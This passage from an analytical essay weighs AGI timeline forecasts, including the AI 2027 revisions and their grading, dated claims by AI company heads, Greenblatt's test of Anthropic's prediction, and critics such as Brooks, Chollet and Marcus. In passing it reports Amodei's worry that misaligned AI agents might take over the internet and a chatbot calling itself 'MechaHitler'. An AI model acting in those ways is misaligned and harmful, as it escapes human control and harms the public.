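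The other two mistakes made the change look bigger than it was. Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved by about two and a half years, from 2028 to the end of 2030. Measuring from 2027 instead of 2028 adds a year, and using Lifland's dates for the new forecast adds about four more. The reports were still right that the forecast had moved later, and a delay of two and a half years in nine months was worth reporting.

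The team was partly responsible for the confusion. Lifland and colleagues conceded that they hadn't displayed their old medians or new most likely years very prominently, and they changed the website to show Kokotajlo's estimates by default. Lifland was also sometimes imprecise about the difference between a median and a most likely year. In August 2026 he told AXRP that the scenario's timing was what the team thought most likely, though people could debate "whether that means the median or the mode or whatever".

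Lifland and colleagues wrote to each publication's contact address. Only one replied, and it denied that its article contained any error. A reader suggested writing directly to the journalists and their editors instead.

### Grading the scenario

In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the scenario with what had happened by the end of 2025. It gave each numerical prediction a pace, where 100% means reality is moving as fast as the scenario and 50% means half as fast.

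| Measure | AI 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs | 85% by mid-2025, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualized revenue | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading US company's advantage over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

Time horizons were moving at 104% of the pace of a typical old-model run that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027, but at only 66% of the pace of the mistaken graph on the website. Progress was therefore either on schedule or about a third too slow, depending on which of the team's curves it was compared with.

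AI's contribution to the speed of software research scored lowest, with a pace of 17%. One of the graders explained on the blog Second Thoughts that this was mostly because the team had lowered its estimate of the starting level. They now thought AI was helping about as much at the end of 2025 as they had originally believed it was at the beginning. The score is therefore a poor measure of how much progress AI made during the year, but it does show that the scenario's starting estimate was too high.

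Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged the scores within each category and then across categories, which gave 58% to 66%, and they settled on about 65%. Averaging all fifteen predictions directly would have given 75%, with a median of 84%. They sensibly rejected that method because seven of the fifteen were about computing power, which they considered less important than what AI can do. Kurzweil's graders faced the same problem of overlapping predictions.

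To turn the pace into a date, they stretched the scenario's calendar. Its takeoff from automated coding to superintelligence fills 2027, which is 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of the pace, this becomes

21 / 0.65 ≈ 32 months and 33 / 0.65 ≈ 51 months

so the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. They then allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, which moved it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

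They also graded the story itself and thought most of it was on track. As predicted, AI agents that could order a meal appeared in 2025 and struggled to find users. But some of these successes were easy. Lifland and Kokotajlo admitted that the passage on how companies train AI was already true when they published it. They were less sure about a prediction that AI would cause no more incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, because in 2025 xAI's chatbot had called itself "MechaHitler". Users had partly encouraged this, and a footnote in the scenario excluded behaviour that users had encouraged. Relying on that footnote isn't reinterpretation, because it was there from the start.

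A missed benchmark forecast doesn't show how much someone should change their date for AGI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* argues that forecasters as a group shouldn't change their views much just because 2025 scores were lower than they expected. People who agree about future scores can still disagree about when AGI will arrive if some of them think the tests are weak evidence of how well AI can do real work.

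The August update raised the estimated pace to between 70% and 90%. Kokotajlo used 75%, which would bring an automated coder in mid-2027. Part of the rise may have come from the team dropping some older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, which had been among the scenario's clearest misses. There are good reasons to drop mid-2025 predictions when estimating the current speed of AI, but the new percentage no longer measures the accuracy of the whole scenario. Comparing it directly with the earlier 65% may therefore overstate how much the forecast has improved.

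In the same update, Lifland and colleagues counted some new failures. The scenario has China merging its AI projects into one national effort in mid-2026, which had not happened. The largest error was about public attention to AI, which had not increased in the survey the team had chosen to measure it. They wondered whether they should have picked a better measure, since AI seemed much more prominent to them. A reader replied that people who work on AI mostly meet others who care about it, so the survey deserved more trust than the team's impression. One of the forecasters agreed that readers with no other information should trust the survey.

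### When revising protects a forecast

Refusing to change a date when the evidence changes makes someone a worse forecaster, but an author who always replaces a forecast before its deadline can never be proved wrong. The pattern of revisions, unlike their number, gives some indication of whether an author is responding to evidence or just putting off the deadline.

If forecasters can predict the direction of their next revision, they should make it now. They also shouldn't revise their forecasts in response to news they expected. When a reader asked whether OpenAI's Astra model had affected the August dates, one of the forecasters said it hadn't, because their forecasting model already includes the arrival of a more powerful AI every few months.

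There is also a limit on how much a well-calibrated forecaster should move around. For a yes-or-no question with a starting probability *p*, the squares of all the changes up to the final answer should add up, on average, to

*p*(1 − *p*)

Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 40% chance of arriving by the end of 2028, so the expected total of their squared changes is 0.24. If they drop to 15% and then return to 40%, those two changes add up to 2 × 0.25² = 0.125, more than half of the expected total, yet they are exactly as uncertain as when they started. One swing like that could be bad luck, but several would suggest that the forecaster is reacting to noise.

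Kokotajlo's median date for AGI has made one such swing, moving about two and a half years later in nine months, then about two years earlier in the next seven. Both moves had stated reasons, and one swing is too few to show that he overreacts. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) makes a good case for following individuals, because a group's average can change just because different people answer.

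Kokotajlo and Lifland also haven't moved closer to each other. Their AGI medians were three years apart when AI 2027 came out and about four years apart in January 2026. On the AI Futures Project's blog, Lifland attributed much of their disagreement about automated coding to a "pure vibes-level difference". In August he called the lack of convergence somewhat concerning, and another member of the team wrote that it was causing him increasing "angst". They have seen the same evidence and built the same model, so their disagreement must come largely from judgements that the evidence has not settled.

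Keeping old forecasts and scoring them prevents revisions from hiding failures, and the AI 2027 team does this better than most. The text of AI 2027 is still available to grade, and the January clarification lists old medians, so the later changes are easy to see. In Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026), Kokotajlo also evaluated his 2021 essay about what 2026 would look like.

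In August Lifland wrote that his 2025 median of 2030 for a superhuman coder now looked more accurate than the old model's December 2028. Nobody has built a superhuman coder yet, so he was comparing both dates with his current opinion rather than with an outcome.

A more serious problem is that the team's forecasts now assume AI will develop as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. When the team made this condition explicit in August, Lifland and colleagues said they had been unclear about it before, though some of them had already been assuming it. The condition makes sense for people who want to know how urgent regulation is. But the same group also published proposals in August for slowing American AI development, and Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September, according to the AI Futures Project's list of posts. If governments or companies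 do slow development, nobody will be able to say for certain whether a forecast that missed its date was wrong. The team could reduce this problem by stating now what would count as a slowdown and how many months each kind should add to the forecast.

If no such slowdown happens, some of the new forecasts are specific enough to test. Halstead, the third forecaster, gives an automated coder a 60% chance of existing by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035. If none exists by the later date, a sceptic who had given it a 10% chance would have assigned 90% to that outcome, while Halstead would have assigned 20%. By Bayes' rule, the odds favouring the sceptic's forecast over Halstead's would rise by a factor of 4.5.

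## Forecasts by the heads of AI companies

Kokotajlo and Lifland are outsiders forecasting what AI companies will build. The heads of those companies also publish forecasts. They see new models before the public does and decide what to build next, which should make them better forecasters. But they also need investors and customers to believe them.

### Altman's gentle singularity

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, opened his June 2025 blog post *The Gentle Singularity* with the words "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." He described several feedback loops. AI already helps researchers improve AI, which he called "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". Income from AI pays for more data centres, and robots may soon build other robots and chip factories.

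Altman worded his dates loosely. He thought 2026 would "likely" bring systems that can "figure out novel insights", and that 2027 "may" bring robots that do tasks in the real world. He expected intelligence and energy to become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s. The forecast for 2026 looks correct, at least in mathematics. OpenAI claimed in September 2026 to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the flow of fluids, though a much smaller discovery would also have counted as a novel insight.

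Altman gave no date for the singularity itself because he expects it to happen "bit by bit". He wrote that an exponential curve "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards". Kevin Kelly had made nearly the same point in 2006 as an objection to the singularity, but Altman uses it to reassure people that they will hardly notice the singularity happening. His opening claim is also hard to test, because nobody can say where on a smooth curve a takeoff starts.

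Kahn (2025), in *Past the event horizon?*, reported heated arguments about that claim on social media. The newsletter Faster, Please!, in *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, interpreted Altman's essay as an attempt to persuade as well as inform. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, thanked Altman for sharing his views but objected that he was telling readers everything would be fine when, by default, it would not be. Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) summarized the essay's thesis as "AI is all upside". That summary is unfair because Altman expects whole classes of jobs to disappear and puts solving the alignment problem (getting AI to act on what people really want) first on his list of things to do, though he spends far more of the essay on the benefits.

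### Anthropic's "powerful AI"

Anthropic made a bolder and more specific prediction. On 6 March 2025 Anthropic (2025) sent the White House its recommendations for a national AI plan, in which it defined "powerful AI" as a system that:

- matches or exceeds Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines;
- can use a computer in all the ways a person working remotely can;
- works through complex tasks on its own for hours, days or weeks;
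- can control laboratory equipment, robots and factory tools through a computer.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had introduced the idea in his October 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace". He added that millions of copies would run at 10 to 100 times human speed, and summed it up as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO thinks AGI in 2026 is possible* reported at the time that he warned it could also take much longer.

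Anthropic has worded the date in several ways. The strongest wording is on its website, in a summary of the recommendations that misreports both the essay and the submission it summarises. The last two rows come from Amodei's 2026 essays *The Adolescence of Technology* and *Policy on the AI Exponential*.

| When | Wording | Earliest date it implies |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024, essay | "could come as early as 2026" | 2026 |
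| March 2025, submission | "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027" | late 2026 |
| March 2025, website | "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027" | late 2026 |
| January 2026, essay | "could be as little as 1–2 years away" | January 2027 |
| June 2026, essay | likely if scaling laws hold "for only a year or two longer" | June 2027 |

"We expect" is a much stronger forecast than "could". The submission also states without qualification that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration", which ends in January 2029.

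### Greenblatt's test

In late 2025 Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, tried to turn the prediction into something that could clearly fail. He gave Anthropic credit for making a forecast at all, but wished it had been more precise. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, he inferred from Amodei's description that powerful AI should be able to do three things:

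- carry out AI research and development with virtually no human help, at least as fast as people would;
- do virtually all the remote scientific work of any given company or laboratory in most relevant fields;
- do the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely.

He would call the prediction clearly false if AI obviously couldn't do any of these by the start of July 2027. That deadline is generous, since he would have read "early 2027" as the first four months of the year. He put the chance of success at about 6%.

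Greenblatt thought AI at least this capable was more likely than not within ten years, and he considered even a 6% chance very concerning. But he objected that Anthropic's date required progress far faster than any trend he could find. METR's trend at the time implied that by the end of 2026 AI would succeed half the time at test tasks that take people 16 hours. He expected real work inside an AI company to be harder than these tests, and allowed for a gap of perhaps one to four years between automating engineering and reaching powerful AI.

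Proponents could answer that AI will speed up its own development. Greenblatt agreed, but expected this to happen later. He estimated that making engineers ten times as productive might speed up AI progress by only about 70%, because progress also depends on computing power and other kinds of work. A sudden breakthrough could still make the forecast come true on time, but he thought breakthroughs large enough to break the trend came about once a decade. At that rate, the chance of one in the sixteen months before March 2027 was about 12%, and not every such breakthrough would have been enough.

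He was more sympathetic to the argument that AI might master software engineering in another eighteen months. Eighteen months earlier it could barely do this work on its own, and now it was fairly good at it. The argument made him less certain of his trends but didn't change his overall view.

Nobody knows what probability Anthropic had in mind, which limits how much we can learn about its forecast from the result in July 2027. Greenblatt assumed about 50%, and himself gave a 94% chance that powerful AI would not arrive by then. If it doesn't arrive, by Bayes' rule the odds shift towards his view by a factor of 1.9 if Anthropic meant 50%, but only 1.25 if it meant 25%. If it does arrive, the odds shift towards Anthropic by a factor of about 8 if it meant 50% and about 4 if it meant 25%.

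### The checkpoints for 2026

Greenblatt didn't want to wait until 2027 to check Anthropic's forecast, so he worked out what should happen earlier if it was right. He started from the AI 2027 scenario, which reaches comparable AI in September 2027. In October 2025 he judged that real progress was about four months behind the scenario. For Anthropic to be right, the scenario's remaining 27 months would have to fit into the 17 months before March 2027, about 60% of their original length.

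| Date | Engineers' speed with AI | What AI can usually do |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 1.8 times | engineering tasks that take a person a day |
| June 2026 | almost 3 times | tasks that take two weeks |
| September 2026 | about 5 times | tasks that take many months |
| December 2026 | – | virtually all research engineering |
| February 2027 | – | virtually all AI research and development |
| March 2027 | – | powerful AI |

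His own forecast was that AI would only reach the March 2026 row in December.

The evidence at the first checkpoint favored Anthropic's forecast. METR reported in May 2026 that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which it had evaluated in March, had a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours. Greenblatt had proposed halving METR's figures to estimate performance on a company's real tasks, which gives at least 8 hours, or one working day. By his own conversion, AI was on Anthropic's schedule in March and about nine months ahead of his, though the halving was only a guess.

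METR can't check the later rows. Two weeks of work is 80 hours, which would need a METR horizon of about 160 hours, and METR considers anything above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Estimates of how much faster engineers work don't help much either, because they differ. In the surveys that Kokotajlo and Lifland used, Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold speedup in April, which is above the June checkpoint. Kokotajlo's estimate in August was twofold, just above the March checkpoint.

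By September, progress seems to have fallen behind the schedule. OpenAI, Anthropic's closest rival, claimed then that its AI could do tasks lasting a few days under human direction, but the schedule's checkpoint was tasks lasting many months. In November, Amodei was still asking for laws to prevent "full recursive self-improvement", which suggests that AI wasn't yet building its successors on its own.

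Greenblatt had said that in this in-between case, he would expect powerful AI sooner than before and Anthropic should probably expect it later. He had also said that even if AI met the June checkpoint, he would raise his estimate only from 6% to about 15%.

Amodei had made one earlier prediction that people could check. In March 2025 he said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and perhaps essentially all of it within twelve. Greenblatt believed the first part had not come true by the deadline. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in January that AI did 90% of the programming for Anthropic's products. The company may have reached that level before the report, but Amodei hadn't limited his prediction to Anthropic.

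Greenblatt also thought the share of code was a poor measure. Anthropic's employees reported that AI sped them up by only 20% to 40% when it probably wrote most of their code. This makes sense if engineers spend most of their time on other things. Someone who spends a quarter of the day writing code becomes only a third faster if AI does all of it instantly.

### As the date approaches

Anthropic hasn't withdrawn the prediction, and "we expect" was still on its website in late November 2026. But the earliest date Amodei mentions has moved later. In October 2024 it was about fifteen months away, in January 2026 it was a year away, and in June it was still a year away. He didn't present either restatement as a change, and in January he introduced the phrase "1–2 years" as something he had already written in 2024.

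A forecaster who gives an event the same chance of happening each year can reasonably keep predicting that it is the same number of years away. Amodei, however, relies on scaling laws, the finding that AI improves predictably with more computing power and training, and he told the Dwarkesh Podcast that his hypothesis hadn't changed since 2017. If progress follows a predictable curve, the forecast date stays fixed and the wait shortens as time passes. Either AI had fallen behind the curve he expected, or he had always meant a wide range of dates, which the website didn't convey. He did say in January that powerful AI might be "considerably further out".

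Amodei's two essays on slowing AI development are mainly about its speed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote in September that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. He worried that in 6 to 12 months, between March and September 2027, a swarm of misaligned AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet. This warning was new, and he worded it as a worry about what could happen.

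Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark went further, saying at the 2026 meetings of the IMF and World Bank that "the singularity is here", according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Co-Founder Jack Clark Sees AI Driving US GDP Toward $44 Trillion*. He meant that AI had begun to speed up the science that produces better AI. He also presented an extreme scenario from Anthropic's economists in which US output grows from about $31 trillion to $44 trillion by 2030. That is roughly 9% a year, which would be extraordinary for a rich country but is less than the 10% that Christiano had offered to bet on. The scenario also describes a future that, on Vinge's strong claim, nobody should be able to predict. Clark used "singularity" for a process that has already started, so his announcement doesn't mean that Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI has come true.

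### OpenAI's research intern

In autumn 2025 OpenAI set itself the goals of having an "automated research intern" by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Greenblatt quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who described such dates as internal planning goals and said the company might be "quite wrong about them". Greenblatt couldn't tell how much the 2028 date was a prediction and how much it was an ambition. Yudkowsky had used the same distinction between prediction and ambition to defend his early dates.

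On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had met the first goal by its own measurements. It defined the intern as a system that, under human direction, can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed human intervention.

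That is consistent with the definition, since real interns need help too, but it shows how much the claim depends on the words "under human direction". A system that finishes a long task after a researcher has corrected it twice saves some of that researcher's time. The intelligence explosion requires systems that finish such tasks alone and so could run in thousands of unsupervised copies.

OpenAI set the goal, defined it and judged the result, much as Kurzweil graded his own predictions. It did meet a public deadline, which few forecasters in this field have done. But a company can achieve its own goal by spending more on it, so the success is better evidence of what OpenAI can build than of how well it forecasts. The 2028 goal will be a harder test, because an automated researcher would have to work with far less direction.

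### Musk's successive dates

Elon Musk, who runs xAI, told *The New York Times* in July 2020 that AI would be vastly smarter than humans in less than five years. In May 2022 he wrote on Twitter that he would be surprised if AGI hadn't arrived by 2029. In March 2024 he posted that AI would probably be smarter than any single human "next year", and a month later he told the fund manager Nicolai Tangen that this would happen the following year or within two years. At Davos in January 2026 he said he expected it by the end of that year, or in 2027 at the latest.

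Musk's 2020 forecast failed, and so did his March 2024 forecast, since at the end of 2025 capable people still did many things better than any AI. His dates have moved in both directions, but since 2024 he has mostly put the goal one or two years away. He has no agreed test for "smarter than any human", so nobody could prove him wrong if he declared success or named another year.

### The charge of commercial interest

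Critics often attribute these forecasts to the forecasters' commercial interests. Ars Technica wrote that many of Altman's statements sounded more like "hustles" or "pitches" than serious thought about the future. Quartz wrote that Amodei's January essay, a long warning about AI's dangers, also "reads as a positioning statement". *Anthropic's Dario Amodei*, an AFP profile in The Standard, reports that some people see him as a humanist and others as a skilled operator who exploits fear of technology to benefit his company.

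Amodei acknowledges that critics accuse Anthropic of hype, "doomerism" and trying to capture its regulators. He says he warns about lost jobs so that people can prepare, and denies being a "prophet of doom". He also limits what he promises. Afifi-Sabet (2026), in *Quote of the day by Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, quotes his remark that intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust", meaning that even a superintelligent AI would have to wait for experiments and other slow processes in the physical world.

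Some evidence suggests he believed in a singularity before he had anything to sell. According to Daily Caller News Foundation's *Mind-Merging With Machines By 2040 Was Reportedly Once The Plan*, which relays a *New York Times* report, he told a friend in 2007 that it would arrive by 2040. If so, Anthropic's business can't be the origin of the belief. It could still have influenced his date, which is now more than a decade earlier, but the enormous improvement in AI since 2007 could also explain the change.

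Amodei's spending is more informative. In February 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution* (Ma, 2026) quoted him as saying that if growth is off by a year, or is fivefold a year instead of tenfold, "then you go bankrupt". Over two years, tenfold growth multiplies income by 100 and fivefold growth by only 25, so a company that bought computing power for tenfold growth but grew fivefold would have four times as much as its income could support. Amodei therefore won't risk Anthropic on its income growing exactly on schedule. This caution is sensible, and it fits a forecaster who thinks powerful AI *could* come by early 2027 better than one who expects it to.

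The most prominent reply to the charge came in September 2026, when Amodei called for the industry to slow down. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports, and Musk wrote "Dario is right". Someone who only wanted to sell more AI would have little reason to call for a slowdown. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) added that Anthropic had repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission.

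Critics saw commercial motives here too. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that Anthropic had just filed draft papers for a stock market listing and that xAI had raised $20 billion. The blogger Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that some readers took Amodei's essay for "a marketing ploy ahead of the IPO", though he chose to take it at face value. A slower race would also benefit whichever company is already ahead.

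The call had required little of the companies when they made it. Anthropic took only one step alone, letting outside evaluators work inside the company, which doesn't by itself slow anything down. The other two steps depended on rival companies and governments, and Trump rejected the idea. Musk added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could hold back new capabilities from release, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

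If promises, warnings and calls for restraint all count as marketing, then calling a forecast marketing doesn't help anyone judge its date, because the charge fits anything an AI executive might say. Comparing the dates with other people's is more useful. Kokotajlo, who has no AI model to sell, has a median for AGI of late 2028. That is later than Anthropic's date, as one would expect if the charge were true, but only by about two years. When Greenblatt wrote, he knew of nobody at Anthropic except Amodei and Clark who expected powerful AI so soon, though many expected it only somewhat later. Employees who own shares also gain from optimism, so money alone doesn't explain the difference. A more important reason may be that the two men speak for the company in public, or that people who expect powerful AI very soon are more likely to found a company to build it.

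A real slowdown should also push back the companies' own dates. OpenAI repeated its March 2028 target less than a week before Amodei published his call for a slowdown. If Altman meant what he said about pacing, he has a reason to push that target back.

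## How critics respond when AI exceeds their expectations

Critics have to explain themselves when AI advances sooner than they predicted, as heads of AI companies do when it advances later than they predicted. A claim that machines won't do something for decades is a forecast, and it can fail as plainly as Modis's forecast that internet use had reached its ceiling. The roboticist Rodney Brooks has given more dates than any other critic, so his forecasts are the easiest to check.

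### Brooks's scorecard

Brooks attached dates to his predictions in January 2018 so that people could hold him to them, and he promised to review them every year until 2050. In most of them, he said that something would happen "no earlier than" a given year. Many readers at the time thought him very pessimistic. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) judged that the predictions had held up "pretty well", though he had been "a little too optimistic" overall.

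| Prediction made in 2018 | Date | Position in 2026, according to Brooks |
|---|---|---|
| "Next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | 2023 to 2027 | arrived in 2023 |
| Conversational agent with long-term context | demo no earlier than 2023, in use in 2025 | too optimistic |
| Robot that can get around almost any US home | demo no earlier than 2026 | no demo yet |
| Robot that carries a parcel from the van into the house | in use no earlier than 2028 | probably not this decade |
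| AI with an ongoing existence, at the level of a mouse | no earlier than 2030 | open |
| Robot as intelligent and attentive as a dog | no earlier than 2048 | open |

A "no earlier than" prediction fails only if the technology arrives before the stated date, so it is correct even if the technology arrives fifty years later or never. Brooks now calls his dates for people on Mars "wildly optimistic", but he expects to mark them as "not wrong" in 2032 and 2036. His record is therefore good evidence that other people's dates were too early, but much weaker evidence that he can predict when anything will happen.

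Language models were the biggest surprise for Brooks in his own field. In January 2023, according to Slashdot's *Rodney Brooks Reviews 5-Year-Old Predictions*, he said people were wrong to see ChatGPT as a sign that everything had changed. A year later he counted language models as his "next big thing". These views are consistent, since something can be big in AI without changing the whole world. But he had predicted something beyond deep learning, and language models, according to the 2026 scorecard, are built on deep networks with many more layers. He was right about the year and that the breakthrough would come from research already published by 2018, but he admits he had no idea it would be language models.

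He may be too hard on himself about the conversational agent. He says that ChatGPT avoids falling into repeated patterns but has no lasting memory beyond the text it is given. But by January 2026, ChatGPT could draw on a user's earlier conversations, a crude form of long-term context. On a generous reading, his 2018 date was about right and he now underrates what AI can do.

Brooks also uses the label "hemming and hawing" for cases where something he expected much later seems to have happened, but not in the way its promoters had promised. His main example is Waymo's driverless taxis, which still depend on people who advise the cars remotely and on gig workers who close doors that passengers leave open. He has a point, because when a power cut disabled San Francisco's traffic lights in December 2025, many Waymos blocked junctions while they waited for a person to confirm what to do.

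In 2018, Brooks predicted that no major US city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032, even in a limited area. Most people would say that Waymo already offers one. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks judged seven of his predictions before their deadlines, leaving 19 open. One of the seven was that such services would not reach 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028. For that prediction, he agreed to count services with remote helpers, saying that the world had changed since he made it. He was still confident of being right, because Waymo expected to be in only ten major cities by the end of 2026 and he couldn't see it growing fivefold in a year. Under the same rule, his 2032 prediction would already be wrong, but he doesn't say whether he will apply the rule there.

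### Hofstadter's change of mind

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, which could only play chess, beat the world champion. According to the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, Hofstadter told a meeting at Google in 2014 that he had been "dead wrong".

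Hofstadter still thought that human-level AI was remote. In a 2008 interview, which Slashdot publicised and *Hofstadter on AI* quotes, he said he was "very glad" that AI had so far to go. If machines had nearly caught up with human minds in a few decades, he would have feared that those minds were not deep. He considered Kurzweil's optimism about AI a pessimistic view of the mind. Critics often say that proponents believe in the singularity because they want to live forever. Hofstadter openly wanted human-level AI to be far off, which was just as good a reason to check his judgement.

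In 2023 he changed his mind. *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI* reproduces part of a podcast interview in which he says he had expected it to take "hundreds of years" for anything even remotely like a human mind to appear. Now part of him said five years, part said twenty, and part had no idea. He also named a specific mistake. He would never have thought that deep thinking could come out of a network whose signals travel in only one direction. (Readers pointed out that a language model takes each word it writes back in as input, so its signals do loop in a limited way.)

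The full transcript, Kim's *Doug Hofstadter*, gives more of Hofstadter's reasoning. In the 1960s he wrote a program that produced random sentences, and he concluded that its words meant nothing because they didn't correspond to anything in the world. He thinks symbols acquire meaning when they correspond to real things consistently over a long time, and that the symbols in today's systems increasingly do. He argues that if their words have meaning, the systems have ideas, and therefore some degree of thought and consciousness. He knew they still made absurd errors, such as a "proof" ChatGPT had given him that every number of the form 3*n* + 1 is odd, although *n* = 1 gives 4.

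This argument is about whether machines think, and it doesn't produce a date. Hofstadter's "5 years" and "20 years" reflect alarm more than calculation, but he has kept moving toward earlier dates. When Horgan (2025) asked in *Hofstadter on Strange Loops, Beauty, Free Will, AI, God, Utopia and Gaza* whether a singularity was approaching, Hofstadter called it "very possible". Around 1993 he wrote an essay called "Who will be we, in 2493?" A few years later he changed the year to 2093, and he now wonders about 2033.

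Hofstadter didn't drop every criticism. The Decoder's *Douglas Hofstadter thinks GPT-4 may undermine the nature of truth* (2023) quotes his warning against treating systems that know the world only through text as reliable authorities on it. Wishful thinking can't explain his revision, which went against his hopes, though fear can distort judgement too. The revision was also less sudden than it looked, since Mitchell reports that he told the 2014 meeting he was "terrified". For years, the public may have heard a more confident critic than his colleagues did.

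### Chollet and the ARC tests

François Chollet, who created the programming library Keras, rejected the idea of an intelligence explosion in a 2017 essay. He argued that intelligence depends on surroundings as well as the brain, and that science already improves itself but needs ever more people and money to keep up a steady pace. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defined intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills. A program that has practised a million chess games may be skilled at chess but not intelligent by this definition.

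He published a test called ARC, later ARC-AGI, to measure the difference. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. People find most of the puzzles easy. The third version replaces the puzzles with small games without instructions, so the player must discover both the goal and how to reach it.

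| Test | Published | Early AI score | Later AI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | 0% (GPT-3, 2020) | 75.7% (OpenAI's o3, December 2024) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | 3% (May 2025) | over 90% (July 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 0.5% (March 2026) | 62.7% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |

The last score comes from the ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Astra scored higher, 99.9%, with software that uses OpenAI's own methods for managing what the model remembers, but the foundation, which Chollet co-founded, treats the lower score as the fair comparison with other models.

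People often accuse Chollet of moving the goalposts, since he brings out a new test whenever AI masters the old one. The accusation has some basis. In June 2024 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him whether a model that matched the average person on ARC within a year would be AGI. Chollet said it quite possibly would, though he would prefer a model trained only on basic knowledge. Six months later o3 reached roughly that level, and he wrote that it wasn't AGI because it still failed some very easy tasks.

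He has a good defence, however. When he announced o3's result, he called it a surprising and important advance and said that people would have to update their intuitions about AI. Before ARC-AGI-2 came out, he also predicted that o3 would score below 30% on it while a smart person would score above 95%. o3 scored 3%. A critic who only wanted to avoid admitting defeat wouldn't have published a forecast that could fail within months. He also said when he would concede that AGI has arrived, which is when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI.

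That rule makes the series of tests informative. ARC-AGI-1 lasted about five years and ARC-AGI-2 about sixteen months. On ARC-AGI-3, AI got more than halfway in six months. Tasks of this kind are evidently getting harder to find, at least ones that fit on a screen. In 2025, Chollet said that he had shortened his own estimate of the time until AGI from about ten years to about five.

Chollet interpreted o3 in a way that protected part of his theory. He had called language models an "off-ramp" from the road to AGI, and he suggested that o3 did something different, searching through possible chains of reasoning until it found one that worked. Nat McAleese, an OpenAI researcher, described models like o3 more simply, as language models with extra training by trial and error. If McAleese was right, language models could do much more than Chollet had expected. This doesn't settle Chollet's case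 against an intelligence explosion, because solving unfamiliar puzzles doesn't show that a system can keep improving itself.

### What Marcus has kept

Gary Marcus listed ten limits of deep learning in *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018), including its need for enormous amounts of data, its difficulty with open-ended reasoning, and answers that nobody could fully trust. In March 2022, less than nine months before ChatGPT came out, he argued in the essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" that bigger networks wouldn't fix these problems. He thought AI needed to combine networks with the explicit rules and symbols of ordinary programs.

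Marcus still complains that language models can't be trusted, and events have supported him. They continue to invent facts, and lawyers have submitted briefs citing cases that don't exist. His specific examples have held up less well. He used to publish simple questions that a model got wrong, but Scott Alexander showed in 2022 that GPT-3 could answer many of the ones GPT-2 had missed. A list of failures shows what one model can't do, but it shows a limit of the method behind it only if bigger models fail in the same way.

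He has also narrowed his claim about a "wall". He says he meant a wall in reliability and reasoning, not an end to all progress, and the essay does concentrate on those problems. In 2025 he argued that o3 and xAI's Grok 4 had vindicated him because they did better when they could write and run ordinary programs. He is partly right, because running a program is the kind of symbol manipulation he had asked for. But the networks learned to write the programs through more training, which he had doubted would get them far.

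Marcus now grades himself as well. In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, Marcus counts 16 of his 17 "high confidence" predictions for 2025 as correct. That is 94%, the same share that Kurzweil first claimed for 2009, and it needs the same checks. If most informed people would have got 15 of the 17 right, Marcus beat them by one. He predicts no AGI in 2026 or 2027, and admits that this will no longer surprise many people. He even doubted that many would publicly disagree, although Musk and Anthropic were both still forecasting something like it by the end of 2027. (His bet with Miles Brundage will give his views a stricter test.)

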